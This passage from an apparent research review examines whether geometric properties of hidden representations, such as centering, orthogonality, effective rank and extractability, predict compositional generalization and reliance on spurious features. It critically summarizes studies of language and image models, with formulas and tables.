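The result depends heavily on centering, in which Lu and colleagues subtract a group's average from each hidden state. Suppose the hidden states for one type of prompt average (10, 0, 0), and two concepts have the states (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1). Their cosine similarity is 0.99, almost entirely because they share a prompt type. After centering, they are (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), which are at right angles.

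Without centering, the correlation for two-hop questions changed from −0.21 to +0.18, so higher interference went with correct answers. Lu and colleagues explain that interference still predicted errors within each group of prompts, but pooling the groups hid this trend because their typical levels of similarity differed. They identified the groups for Llama 3.2 3B by looking at plots of its hidden states. For the larger models, they used automatic clustering, which is easier to apply to a new model.

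They also had to choose a layer and, for languages, the number of directions to keep. They tried keeping enough directions to explain 85%, 90%, 95% and 99% of the variance, and chose 99%. The best layers were mostly near the middle of the network. They made these choices on the 10% validation set, for which they already knew whether the model answered correctly.

The method therefore still needs tests of some of the combinations it is meant to predict. With a thousand facts and twenty languages, it would need 2,000 tests to predict the other 18,000 combinations. An auditor could also use those 2,000 results to train a different predictor, so a fair comparison would give every method the same data.

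### Does combining concepts require right angles?

A theorem about image recognition suggests that they do. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026) considers a network that turns each image into a vector, and linear classifiers that identify concepts such as color and shape from that vector. The classifiers train on some combinations of concepts but must recognize each concept in every combination. They must also give the same probabilities whichever permitted set of combinations they trained on.

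If each concept has two values and the classifiers learn by gradient descent on a standard loss, Uselis and colleagues prove that the image vectors must have a particular structure. The vector *z* of an image with concept values $c_1, \dots, c_k$ must be a sum of one part per concept, and changes in different concepts must be at right angles:

$$z = \sum_{i=1}^{k} u_{i,c_i}, \qquad (u_{i,1}-u_{i,0})\cdot(u_{j,1}-u_{j,0}) = 0 \quad \text{for } i \neq j$$

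For example, if a red square is at (0, 0), a blue square at (2, 0) and a red circle at (0, 1), then a blue circle must be at (2, 1). Changing the color always adds (2, 0), and changing the shape always adds (0, 1). The theorem puts no such condition on different values of one concept, such as red and blue.

Under the same assumptions, this structure is also enough for the classifiers to recognize new combinations, but not for every task that uses the concepts. Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024), in *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?*, studied simplified models that compute outputs from cleanly separated concepts. Given a new pair of concepts, these models can only add up one value for each. That works for adding two numbers, but not for inferring that A and C belong together because A matches B and B matches C. Even on tasks that addition can solve, biased training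 data can make the models partly memorize examples or rely on a shortcut.

Real vision models only partly have this structure. In the CLIP, SigLIP and DINO families, Uselis and colleagues found that sums of this kind explained roughly 40% to 60% of the variation in image vectors, compared with 12% to 42% for a random baseline. The average cosine similarity between changes in different concepts was about 0.09 to 0.12, compared with 0.32 in an untrained network. Models whose image vectors were closer to perfect sums were also better at recognizing concepts in unfamiliar combinations.

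This supports the general idea behind compositional interference, but Uselis and colleagues compare whole models, while Lu and colleagues compare questions within a model. Recognizing that a circle is blue also doesn't require a model to find an intermediate result and then use it.

### Measuring how vectors combine

An and Du (2026), in *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model*, measure how regularly vectors combine instead of the angle between them. They fit a function, written ⋆, that predicts the hidden state for a phrase such as "jump twice" from the hidden states for its parts. Their homomorphism error is the average distance *d* between the prediction and the actual state Φ:

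$$HE = \mathbb{E}\big[d\big(\Phi(e_1 \circ e_2),\; \Phi(e_1) \star \Phi(e_2)\big)\big]$$

Here $e_1 \circ e_2$ is the phrase made from the parts $e_1$ and $e_2$. A low error means one rule describes how the model combines many parts.

An and Du trained small transformers on commands like those in SCAN and inserted up to 15 meaningless words into the training data. As they added more, the error for operators such as "twice" rose from about 0.002 to 0.012, and accuracy on new commands fell from about 47% to 42%. A curve fitted to the averages at each noise level had an r² of 0.73. The fit is close, but the change in accuracy is small, and the added noise may have affected error and accuracy separately. The number of layers made little difference to either.

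An and Du also trained models to keep the error low, which raised accuracy by a statistically significant amount (p = 0.023). But it is unclear what this training changed. They define the hidden state of the whole phrase as the average of the states for its two parts, and the fitted function receives both of those states in this experiment. A function that averaged them would have zero error in any model, however badly that model combined concepts.

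The method also needs hidden states from combined phrases, so it gives less advance notice than compositional interference, which needs only the parts.

### When similarity helps

Similarity predicts failure here, although it predicted success in the clustering studies, because the two sets of studies compare different pairs of vectors. Cohesion compares hidden states for the same author, reached through different books, and the language unification score compares representations of the same fact in two languages. A model benefits when these are similar. Interference compares representations that a model has to keep apart, such as those of a fact and of the language of the answer.

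Some concepts need to be similar in one respect and different in another. *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018) recounts an early result on SCAN, in which networks failed to use a new verb, "to dax", correctly because its vector did not resemble those of known verbs. The vectors for "jump" and "walk" should therefore share something that marks them as verbs and differ in ways that distinguish the two actions. Centering may matter so much partly because subtracting a group's average removes what its members have in common.

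Overlap can also help when two concepts tend to occur together. Prieto and colleagues trained a small network to compress lists of words from Wikipedia passages and then reconstruct them. The network gave related words similar directions, so "December" in a passage helped it reconstruct "Christmas". *Spectral Superposition* (2026) calls this kind of overlap structural, as opposed to incidental, because it reflects real relationships in the data. According to *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), networks tend to put correlated features at right angles if there is room, and close together if there isn't.

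In OLMo 7B and Qwen2.5 14B, accuracy did not rise steadily within the tenth of two-hop questions with the highest interference, and Lu and colleagues suggest that helpful overlap may explain this. The two-hop vectors may also contain another kind of helpful overlap. For example, the component questions "author of *1984*" and "birth year of George Orwell" both involve Orwell, and a shared representation of him should make the two steps easier to connect. The score counts any such overlap as interference.

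### Predicting errors and predicting strategies

Compositional interference predicts whether a model will answer incorrectly, but not how it reaches its answer. A model that has memorized the answer to a two-hop question doesn't need to combine the two hops, so interference between them should matter less. Lu and colleagues offer a similar explanation, which they did not test, for why the prediction failed in Chinese. Qwen2.5 was trained on a lot of Chinese text, so it may recall some facts directly in Chinese without going through a form closer to English.

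One could check this using the two-hop tasks, since Khandelwal and Pavlick have already measured how strongly the intermediate result appears in many of them. The test is whether interference predicts errors better in tasks where that result appears strongly. If it does, then a task where the interference score doesn't predict errors would provide indirect evidence that the model uses a shortcut there.

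*Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (Zeng and Wang, 2026) links angles to strategy more directly. In its task, a model learns by trial and error whether to answer "left" or "right" to each of four nonsense words, and then all the correct answers reverse without warning. In some sessions, the model changed its answers to the other words after a single error, which suggests that it had inferred the reversal. In others, it relearned the words one by one. The model's hidden states encoded the current rule and the current word along nearly perpendicular directions only in the sessions where it seemed to infer the reversal.

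The geometry also seems to contribute to the inference, because training that pushed the higher layers toward this geometry made such sessions 2.7 times as common. But Zeng and Wang recorded the hidden states during the task, when the model's answers after a reversal already show which strategy it is using.

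## Do anisotropy, rank and dimension predict how a model will generalize?

In small language models, anisotropy, rank and dimension predict almost nothing that the training settings don't already predict. They are more predictive in image classifiers, where networks whose hidden states use more dimensions tend to generalize better to new categories. The studies behind these results measured prediction error, accuracy or properties of text, not the model's internal strategy.

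### Is anisotropy harmful?

Kulkarni and colleagues review a long disagreement on this question. Since 2019, researchers have described word vectors crowding into a narrow cone as a "representation degeneration problem". A later study found that more anisotropic models are more biased toward frequent words. But when another group evened out the vectors, the gains were often not statistically significant. Two studies also found that anisotropy does not harm text clustering.

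Researchers also disagree about what causes anisotropy. A common explanation is that frequent words dominate the updates during training and push the vectors of rare words in similar directions. Others attribute it to the transformer's attention mechanism or to Adam, a popular algorithm for updating weights. One group argues that a few "rogue" dimensions dominate the usual measurements. If so, average cosine similarity is a poor measure of the remaining dimensions.

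Li and colleagues (2025) report the finding most closely related to strategy. According to Kulkarni and colleagues' summary, low effective rank was associated with memorizing short word sequences, and high effective rank with generalizing and learning connections between distant words. However, most of the evidence that low rank harms performance comes from one model family, Pythia.

### 108 small language models

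To test the link more widely, Kulkarni and colleagues trained 108 models of the OLMo design on the Pile, a large public text collection. They trained 18 models at each of six sizes, from 4 to 75 million parameters, varying the amount of training text, the learning rate, the batch size (how much text the model processes between updates) and the weight decay (how strongly training pulls weights toward zero).

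Besides effective rank, the study uses two other measures of the unembedding matrix. One is the average cosine similarity between the vectors $w_i$ of all *v* tokens:

$$A = \frac{1}{v(v-1)}\sum_{i \neq j}\cos(w_i, w_j)$$

Kulkarni and colleagues call this angular variability, although a high value means that the angles vary little. The other measure, isotropy, compares how strongly the vectors favor each of the matrix's main directions *c*:

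$$I = \frac{\min_c Z(c)}{\max_c Z(c)}, \qquad Z(c) = \sum_{i=1}^{v} e^{\,c \cdot w_i}$$

An isotropy of 1 means the vectors favor no direction. Suppose a vocabulary has four tokens, three with the vector (1, 0) and one with (0, 1). The average cosine similarity is 0.5. *Z* is 9.2 in the first direction and 5.7 in the second, so isotropy is 0.62. The effective rank is 1.93 out of a possible 2, or 96%. Judged by effective rank, the vectors look almost perfectly spread out, although in half of all pairs the two vectors are identical.

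Across the 108 models, those with a higher effective rank tended to have a lower prediction error. The Spearman correlation, which compares rankings instead of raw values, was −0.70. But larger models trained on more text tend to have both a higher effective rank and a lower error. Kulkarni and colleagues therefore also calculated partial correlations, which measure the relationship that remains after removing what model size and training settings can predict.

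| Measure | Error on familiar text | With controls | Error on unfamiliar code | With controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective rank, unembedding | −0.70 | −0.13 | −0.67 | −0.13 |
| Average cosine, unembedding | 0.60 | −0.17 | 0.58 | −0.23 |
| Isotropy, unembedding | −0.24 | −0.28 | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Effective rank, final hidden states | 0.77 | −0.12 | 0.83 | 0.12 |
| Average cosine, final hidden states | 0.39 | −0.03 | 0.13 | −0.03 |

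With controls, only two of these correlations are statistically significant: isotropy for familiar text (−0.28) and average cosine similarity for code (−0.23). Before the controls, a high effective rank of the unembedding matrix went with low error, but a high effective rank of the final hidden states went with high error, so we can't say in general that models do better when they use more directions.

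Effective rank also ranged from 40% to 80% of the maximum among 28-million-parameter models with nearly the same error, around 5. The error on familiar text predicted the error on code much better, and the relationship was nearly linear. This was not a severe test of generalization, though, because the Pile contains a good deal of code.

Effective rank may be more closely related to error in larger models. Among models of the same size, the partial correlation between effective rank and error on familiar text was 0.02 for the 4-million-parameter models and −0.48 for the 75-million-parameter ones, the only size where it was statistically significant. Kulkarni and colleagues suggest that their settings more often gave the small models too large a batch, which keeps the rank high while performance suffers. With 18 models per size, the trend is too uncertain to extend to models with billions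 of parameters.

Effective rank was more useful for predicting the damage from quantization, which stores a model's weights with less precision to save memory. In the 4-million-parameter models, error after quantization rose almost steadily as effective rank fell. Some of these models had performed well before quantization despite a very low rank. When Kulkarni and colleagues instead fine-tuned the models on Python code, neither rank nor the original error reliably predicted the result.

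### Training settings shape the geometry

Larger batches consistently raised the effective rank, but the error fell only up to a certain batch size and then rose. Kulkarni and colleagues attribute the effect on rank to word frequency. In a small batch, frequent words supply most of the updates and repeatedly push the token vectors in similar directions. A large batch averages over more words, which keeps the vectors spread out.

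Stronger weight decay also raised the rank, although the smallest models performed best with weak decay. Developers usually lower the learning rate toward the end of training. Lowering it to only 10% of its peak, instead of 1% or 0%, gave models a higher rank and a higher error. Training on more text also raised the rank but lowered the error. These runs used larger batches too, which may account for some of the rise in rank. Whether rank correlates positively or negatively with error can therefore depend on which settings a developer varies.

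This makes the evidence from Pythia look weaker. Pythia-14M, a model with 14 million parameters, gets worse near the end of training just as its effective rank drops sharply, and researchers had attributed the decline to the low rank. Kulkarni and colleagues trained an OLMo model with the same configuration except for one feature of its attention layers, and neither the decline nor the drop in rank occurred. When they then trained the OLMo model on less text with a small batch, its rank fell substantially but its error did not rise.

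Low rank alone is therefore not enough to cause the decline. The drop in Pythia was much more abrupt, so a sudden change might still be a warning sign. Kulkarni and colleagues suspect that Pythia's attention design is the cause, but they did not test this further.

### Measuring clusters by how easily they separate

Chou and colleagues derive their measures from how hard it is to tell two kinds of image apart. The critical dimension $N_{\text{crit}}$ is the number of random dimensions in which a flat boundary can separate the classes at least half the time. Calculating it does not require trying out boundaries.

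The calculation of critical dimension starts with a random direction *t* and two clouds of points, each made up of 50 hidden states from one class. It picks one point inside each cloud, called an anchor point, so that the plane through the origin and the two anchor points contains as much of *t* as possible. The squared length of the part of *t* in that plane is *a*, and the critical dimension is the average of *a* over many random directions. Anchor points tend to be the ones that matter most for drawing a boundary between the classes, so a few irrelevant outliers have little influence on the result.

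Each anchor point is then split into the average anchor point of its class, which serves as the cloud's center, and a deviation from that center. Let *b* be the same squared length as *a* but calculated from the deviations alone. A further quantity, *c*, is a version of *b* that shrinks when the deviations are small compared with the centers. For *P* classes, the three measures are

$$D_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[b]}{P}, \qquad 1 + R_{\text{eff}}^{-2} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[b]}{\mathbb{E}[c]}, \qquad \Psi_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[c]}{\mathbb{E}[a]}$$

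Everything except $\mathbb{E}[a]$ then cancels in the earlier formula for the critical dimension. For example, if the averages of *a*, *b* and *c* for two classes are 10, 18 and 9, the effective dimension is 9, the radius is 1 and the utility is 0.9. The critical dimension is then (2 × 9) / (0.9 × 2) = 10.

According to the formula, a lower effective dimension makes the familiar classes easier to separate, but Chou and colleagues found that it also predicts worse performance on new classes. A network that squeezes all pictures of dogs into a small, flat cluster can easily tell dogs from cats, but it may have discarded the differences between a poodle and a terrier. Utility falls when a network compresses its clusters in ways that don't help separation.

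### From ten familiar categories to a hundred new ones

Chou and colleagues trained image classifiers of five designs on CIFAR-10. They used two training algorithms and, for each, 16 combinations of learning rate and weight decay, with three random starts. All the networks learned the training images almost perfectly and scored between 88% and 95% on test images. Chou and colleagues then froze each network and trained a linear classifier on its hidden states to recognize the 100 categories of CIFAR-100, none of which appear in CIFAR-10.

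Networks with nearly the same test accuracy on CIFAR-10 could differ widely in accuracy on the new categories. CIFAR-10 accuracy predicted these differences weakly and inconsistently, as did simple statistics such as the number of active units. Effective dimension, utility and the participation ratio correlated strongly with accuracy on the new categories in all five designs. These correlations held when Chou and colleagues changed the size of the networks or took the new categories from ImageNet, a larger collection. The results were similar when they measured the clusters on the training images, so the forecast needs no extra data.

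The measures work only for comparing trained networks of similar accuracy. Untrained networks also have a very high dimension, and they generalize poorly. The results also don't extend to every kind of unfamiliar image. When Chou and colleagues kept the ten original categories but added noise, fog or other damage to the images, ordinary test accuracy was the best predictor.

### Choosing between two sets of weights

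The software library PyTorch offers two sets of trained weights for many image networks. The newer set is always more accurate on ImageNet. For 20 of these networks, Chou and colleagues predicted which set would do better on nine other image collections, including flowers, cars, aircraft and skin lesions. They chose the set with the higher effective dimension and utility on ImageNet, and made no prediction if either difference was within the margin of error.

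In one network, RegNet-Y 800MF, the newer weights raised ImageNet accuracy from 76.4% to 78.8% but lowered the effective dimension from 11.3 to 9.4. Accuracy on aircraft fell from 42.3% to 30.1%. The published results list predictions for 14 networks, giving 126 comparisons. Choosing the better weights by geometry was right in 92 of them (73%), while choosing the weights with the higher ImageNet accuracy was right in only 37%.

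This contrast makes geometry look more informative than it was. In 13 of the 14 networks, geometry favored the older weights. Someone who always chose the older weights, without measuring anything, would have been right in 85 of the 126 comparisons (67%). Geometry did better than this rule only on Wide ResNet-50, where it correctly favored the newer weights on eight of the nine collections. But the rule is only obvious in hindsight, since developers normally choose the more accurate weights. Making no prediction when differences were small also seems to have been the right choice. If the 37% covers all 20 networks, as it appears to, neither set had a clear advantage in the six that received no prediction.

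The method did worst on the two largest networks, both vision transformers. It made one correct prediction out of nine for ViT-H and four out of nine for ViT-L. Other geometric measures were right between 62% and 76% of the time, so the more elaborate ones may not be worth the extra effort. The choice of weights mattered less when Chou and colleagues fine-tuned the whole network instead of freezing it, because both sets eventually reached similar accuracy.

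### A strong result across 52 image networks

*On the Relationship Between Representation Geometry and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (Yadav, 2026) provides the best numerical evidence that geometry predicts generalization. Yadav collected 52 trained ImageNet classifiers from 13 design families, with accuracies from 58% to 86%, and computed the participation ratio of each one's final hidden states over a whole set of images. This measure requires no labels, unlike the measures of individual classes.

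Networks with higher dimension tended to be more accurate. After Yadav controlled for the number of parameters, the correlation was 0.75 with images from CIFAR-10 and 0.67 with images from ImageNet. For CIFAR-10, this means dimension accounted for about 56% of the variation in accuracy that size left unexplained. In a smaller experiment with 11 networks trained from scratch, dimension also began to predict final accuracy early in training. These results are impressive for a measurement that takes little compute, although networks from the same family are not fully independent observations.

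Yadav presents effective dimension as useful across domains, but what it means changes from one domain to another. In eight language models fine-tuned to judge whether a film review is positive, the correlation between effective dimension and accuracy was −0.96. The most accurate model had an effective dimension of 1.3 and the least accurate had 4.4. In four models that had to choose among three answers, the correlation was −0.94.

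The number of classes probably explains the reversal. A model that separates two classes cleanly needs only one direction, while a thousand ImageNet classes can fill up to 999. A higher dimension would then be a good sign in an ImageNet network but suggest leftover noise in a sentiment classifier. An observer would need to know the task to tell whether a higher dimension is good or bad.

Yadav also studied 15 models that generate text, but did not compare their geometry with their accuracy. The reported correlation of 0.69 is between the dimension of the final layer and "total compression", defined as

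$$C = \log\frac{d_{\text{last}}}{d_{\text{first}}}$$

The formula includes the final layer's dimension, $d_{\text{last}}$, so we should expect some correlation even if neither number is related to performance.

To show that geometry affects accuracy, Yadav added random noise to the final hidden states of three image networks. Dimension rose and accuracy fell, the opposite of the pattern across the 52 networks. But the noise could have reduced accuracy directly rather than by changing the geometry. The effects also varied widely. At the strongest noise level, ResNet18's dimension rose from 10 to 229 and it lost only 1.5 percentage points of accuracy, while DenseNet121 lost 76.

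### Why the two main studies disagree

Kulkarni and colleagues advise against using geometry to predict performance, while Chou and colleagues recommend it. Much of the disagreement comes from their different definitions of generalization. The language models were tested on a different kind of text, but their task was still to predict the next token. The test with damaged images also kept the same categories. In both cases, performance on familiar data was the best predictor. Geometry predicted performance well when a network had to learn new categories, which depends on information the network may not have needed before.

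The comparisons also differed in how much performance varied. Chou and colleagues deliberately trained networks with similar test accuracy, so accuracy could predict little. The language models' performance varied much more, because the models ranged from 4 to 75 million parameters and were trained on 8 to 128 billion tokens.

The measures also describe different things. Effective rank summarizes an entire unembedding matrix, while Chou and colleagues measure each class's cluster in the hidden states that the new classifier will use. Whether the formula refers to a task seems less important, because the participation ratio also predicted performance on new categories well, even though it doesn't account for how separable the classes are.

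In language models, the link between rank and error looked strongest at the largest size tested, but the predictions for image models failed worst on the largest networks, so size does not offer a simple explanation for the difference between the two sets of results.

### Text length and the model that reads it

The length of a text can affect its geometric measures. In *Geometric Metrics and LLMs*, Yusupov, Antipina and colleagues (2026) tested eight such measures on texts written by people and by eight language models. They computed the measures from the hidden states of six other models, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, that processed each text. The human texts averaged 135 tokens, while some models' texts averaged up to 250.

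Two of the measures correlated above 0.7 with text length. One was the Schatten norm, which combines the singular values of the hidden states into a measure of total size. The norm tends to grow with length because a longer text contributes more vectors. To correct for this, Yusupov and colleagues fitted a straight line to predict each measure from length and kept only the difference between the actual and predicted values. After this correction, the Schatten norm lost most of its ability to distinguish between the models that had written the texts. For effective rank, the share of variation that reflected which model had written the text fell only from 18% to 16%.

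On human texts, between 88% and 97% of the variation in the measures came from which of three models processed the text rather than from the text itself, so raw scores from different models can't be compared directly. The measures also didn't track text quality in general. After controlling for length, most correlations with standard text metrics were below 0.3. The clearest exceptions were two estimates of dimension, which correlated with variety of vocabulary at about 0.54.

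Geometry did help with a narrower task, guessing which of six models wrote a text. Adding all eight measures to ordinary text statistics raised accuracy from 69% to 78%. Geometry also detected severe damage from quantization in one model, but not the milder damage that developers commonly accept.

### Pooling across languages

In *Structure, Association, and Decision Value*, Ogunade (2026) asked whether geometry could identify questions that a small model should pass to a larger one. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, in 15 African languages. One measure was angular dispersion, which is low when the vectors of a text's tokens all point the same way. If $u_i$ is the *i*-th of *n* token vectors, scaled to length 1, then

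$$\text{dispersion} = 1 - \Big\| \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i \Big\|$$

Across all 9,000 examples, dispersion in a middle layer had a correlation of 0.296 with how much the larger model raised the probability of the correct answer. Within individual languages, the average correlation was only 0.061. Languages differ both in their typical dispersion and in how much the larger model helps, which can raise the pooled correlation. Suppose every text in one language has a dispersion of 0.2 and a gain of 5 points, and every text in another has a dispersion of 0.4 and a gain of 15. The pooled correlation is then perfect, even though knowing a text's dispersion adds nothing to knowing its language. In Ogunade's data, differences between languages accounted for 76% of the variation in dispersion.

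Pooling examples across languages can also hide a relationship. Effective rank had a correlation of −0.009 across all examples but −0.127 within languages. An analyst who looked only at the pooled figures would keep dispersion and discard effective rank, even though effective rank has the stronger correlation within languages. Centering corrects the same kind of distortion when researchers measure angles between concepts.

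The surviving correlation was statistically significant, with a *p*-value of about 10⁻³¹, but of little practical use. Effective rank predicted how much the larger model raised the probability of the correct answer, but not whether it changed a wrong answer into a right one. Ogunade then tested several ways of choosing which questions to pass to the larger model, in the 11 languages where the small model beat guessing. Accuracy was 57.7% when the larger model answered every question, and 54.5% when it answered only the 60% selected using the best available signals. A perfect selection of the same size would have given 68.8%.

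### Straight paths through representation space

Whether geometry goes with success can also depend on the format of the task. As a model reads a text, its hidden states at successive tokens trace a path. Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, measured how sharply this path turns in Gemma 2 27B, an open model from Google. If $x_k$ is the hidden state at token *k*, the step to the next token is $v_k = x_{k+1} - x_k$, and the angle of the turn is

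$$\theta_k = \arccos\frac{v_k \cdot v_{k+1}}{\|v_k\|\,\|v_{k+1}\|}$$

The states (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 0) lie on a straight line, so the angle between the two steps is 0 degrees. Replacing the last state with (1, 1) makes the angle 90 degrees. Straightening is the average angle in the first layer minus the average angle in a later one. The idea is that a straight path makes the next state easier to predict by continuing in the same direction.

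Hosseini and colleagues placed 36 common words at random on a six-by-six grid and gave the model long walks through the grid, in which each word was followed by one of its neighbors. As the model saw more of the walk, it gave higher scores to words that could come next, and the path of its representations became straighter. Across five context lengths, straightening correlated at 0.99 with the scores of neighboring words and at 0.87 with their lead over the other words. These high correlations are not surprising, because each is based on only five averages and both quantities rise with context length. The path also used fewer dimensions as predictions improved, the reverse of the pattern in image networks.

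The link disappeared when the prompt consisted of separate examples, such as countries followed by their capitals. With more examples, the path became straighter over the fixed marker that introduces each answer, but not over the answer itself, even though Hosseini and colleagues analyzed only correct answers. In riddles, the path over the answer became less straight as the number of examples grew.

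Hosseini and colleagues conclude that the model uses different strategies for different tasks. Their study comes closest in this section to addressing strategy, but they inferred the strategies from the type of task and did not alter the hidden states to test whether the answers changed. The two-hop prompts in the offset study also consist of separate examples, so straightening may reveal little about whether a model identifies a book's author as a step toward giving the author's birth year.

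## Can the representation before fine-tuning predict which feature a model will rely on?

In small controlled experiments, the representation before fine-tuning can predict which feature a model will rely on. When two features fit the training data equally well, a network tends to rely on the one that was easier to extract before training. Enough training examples where that feature gives the wrong answer can prevent this. But the forecaster must name both features in advance and label examples of each, and the language models in the main experiments are small and old.

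### Two rules that fit the same examples

A standard task for language models is to decide whether one sentence follows from another. "The lawyer followed the judge" does not imply "the judge followed the lawyer", although both sentences contain the same words. In MNLI, a large training set for this task, the second sentence follows from the first in about 90% of the pairs with this kind of overlap. A model can therefore do well by checking for shared words. In 2019, researchers found that BERT, a language model from Google, failed on pairs where this rule gives the wrong answer. Others had recovered who did what to whom from BERT's representations with more than 90% accuracy, so this is another case where a model encodes information but does not use it.

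In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) distinguish the target feature, which determines the right answer, from a spurious feature, which merely tends to occur with the target feature. They wanted to know why a model that encodes both would prefer the spurious one.

Which features a model relies on depends on more than its training data. *UNMASK* (2026) tested whether ten suspicious patterns in MNLI causally affect the predictions of two model architectures. Six affected both, and three more affected only BERT.

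### Decoding features from an untrained network

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, looked for an explanation in untrained networks. They generated images of ten shapes in ten textures and ten colors, and ran them through two image networks, AlexNet and ResNet-50, with random weights. They trained linear decoders to identify each feature from the hidden states. Color was the easiest to decode, followed by shape and then texture.

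Next, they trained the networks on images in which either of two features was enough to predict the label. After training, color was easier to decode than shape when those two were paired, and shape was easier to decode than texture. Sometimes training made the less decodable feature harder to decode than it had been in the untrained network, even though it predicted the label perfectly.

The match with the untrained networks is suggestive, but there were only two pairs, and guessing at random would get both winners right a quarter of the time. Decodability after training also doesn't prove that a network relies on a feature. A second experiment tested reliance more directly, using strings of 32 binary digits instead of images. Half the digits encoded an easy feature that a single linear layer can extract, and the other half encoded a hard one that requires a nonlinear combination of digits.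 To measure reliance on one feature, Hermann and Lampinen made the other uninformative in the test data. When the hard feature matched the label 90% of the time, the network relied more on the easy one even if the easy one matched only 80% of the time. They suggest that analyzing untrained networks could be "a cheap way to predict which features a model might use".

Measuring the representation at a single layer may miss part of how a network comes to rely on a shortcut. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, trained some blocks of layers in image networks on clean data and others on data with a shortcut, then compared accuracy on clean images. No single block accounted for the whole loss of accuracy. Early layers contributed mostly by encoding the spurious feature, and later layers mostly by losing the intended one.

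### Measuring extractability in bits

A decoder's final accuracy is a crude measure, because it can be nearly 100% for two features even when one takes far more examples to learn. Lovering and colleagues therefore used minimum description length (MDL), which Voita and Titov had introduced for this purpose in 2020. MDL is the number of bits needed to tell someone who already has the representations which examples have a feature.

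Suppose a sender wants to communicate 400 labels in blocks of 100. The receiver knows nothing about the feature at first, so each label in the first block costs one bit. Both sides then train the same classifier on that block and use its predictions to compress the next one. If the classifier gives the correct label a probability of *p*, the label costs $-\log_2 p$ bits. They retrain the classifier after every block. With $n_1$ labels in the first block and *B* blocks in total, the description length is

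$$\text{MDL} = n_1 + \sum_{i=2}^{B}\;\sum_{j \in \text{block } i} -\log_2 p_{i-1}(y_j \mid x_j)$$

Here $p_{i-1}$ is the prediction of the classifier trained on all blocks before block *i*. If a feature is easy and the classifier gives correct labels a probability of 0.99 on every block after the first, the total is about 104 bits. If the feature is harder and the probability is 0.6 on the second block, 0.7 on the third and 0.9 on the fourth, the total is about 240 bits.

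Lovering and colleagues compare two features by dividing the description length of the spurious feature by that of the target. A ratio above 1 means the target is easier to extract. If the easy feature here is the spurious one, the ratio is 104/240, or 0.43.

### How many counterexamples a model needs

The other half of Lovering and colleagues' hypothesis concerns the training data. A counterexample contains the spurious feature without the target feature, so it is evidence against relying on the spurious feature. They varied the share of counterexamples from 0% to 50%.

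The first experiment used a small network that classified sequences of ten numbers. The spurious feature was always the presence of the number 2, which had a description length of about 400 bits across 200,000 sequences. When the target was the presence of the number 1, which is just as simple, the network learned to ignore the 2 even though counterexamples made up only 0.1% of the data. When the target was whether the first and last numbers match, the description length was about 398,000 bits, roughly twice the length of the uncompressed labels, because the classifiers overfitted and made confident mistakes. On this target, the network kept making errors even when counterexamples made up a large share of the data.

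The main experiment fine-tuned five language models to recognize grammatical sentences. In one dataset, the target feature was whether the verb agrees with its subject, and the spurious feature was a singular noun just before the verb. "The piano teachers of the lawyer wound the handyman" has both features. "The piano teachers of the lawyer wounds the handyman" has only the spurious one, so it is a counterexample.

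For each of 20 such datasets, Lovering and colleagues recorded the smallest share of counterexamples at which a model performed almost perfectly. The easier the target was to extract relative to the spurious feature, the fewer counterexamples the model needed. The rank correlation was −0.82 in BERT, −0.74 in RoBERTa, −0.67 in T5 and −0.50 in GPT-2. In some datasets with an easily extractable target, models did not rely on the spurious feature even when trained without counterexamples.

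With 20 independent datasets, the 95% interval for BERT would run from about −0.6 to −0.9. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because all 20 datasets come from three grammatical rules. Lovering and colleagues also note that they did not show that extractability causes reliance. One could test this by first training a model on something that makes the target easier to extract, then checking whether it needs fewer counterexamples.

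### The same pattern in reinforcement learning

*Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* repeated the design with a training method closer to the one companies use for chatbots. GPT-2 received the start of a film review and had to continue it. A second model rewarded GPT-2 for positive text if the target feature was present in the prompt, and for negative text otherwise. For four of the six tasks, the table shows the share of counterexamples GPT-2 needed to earn a high reward on prompts containing only the spurious feature.

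| Target feature | Spurious feature | Description length, spurious / target | Counterexamples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even number of spaces | Hyphen at the start | 0.19 | 50% |
| High rating out of 10 | The word "review" | 0.57 | 5% |
| "Film" instead of "movie" | "A" at the start | 0.65 | 1% |
| Hyphen at the start | Even number of spaces | 5.64 | None |

The order is as predicted, but a high reward on these prompts does not always mean that GPT-2 learned the target. In most tasks with hard targets, it did badly on prompts that contained the target alone, which never appeared in training. When the space-counting task included many counterexamples, GPT-2 seems to have learned to write negative text regardless of the prompt. The study also excluded runs in which training failed on prompts with neither feature. For a larger GPT-2, the study used description lengths measured on the smaller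 one.

### Availability and predictivity

These experiments compare features that differ in many ways, such as a hyphen and a count of spaces. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, separated two properties they could set independently. Predictivity is how often a feature indicates the right label. Availability is how easily a network can extract the feature from its input. They built each input *x* from a spurious feature $z_s$ and a core feature $z_c$, their term for the target:

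$$x = \alpha_s z_s w_s + \alpha_c z_c w_c$$

The vectors $w_s$ and $w_c$ are random directions of length 1, and the α's set how far the input moves along each direction when the corresponding feature changes. Raising $\alpha_s$ makes the spurious feature more available without making it more predictive.

Hermann and colleagues compared each network's reliance on the spurious feature with that of a statistically optimal classifier. When both features had a predictivity of 0.9, networks relied more on the more available one. If the difference in availability was large enough, they relied more on the spurious feature even when it was less predictive. Deeper networks were more biased toward the more available feature.

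In a simplified theory of very wide networks with one hidden layer, linear networks have no bias toward available features. Networks with ReLU units, a common nonlinear component, are more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product $\alpha\mu$, where μ rises with predictivity. A predictivity of 0.9 corresponds to a μ of 1.28, and 0.85 to 1.04. In this idealized setting, a ReLU network is therefore more sensitive to the less predictive of these two features if its α is more than about 1.24 times as large.

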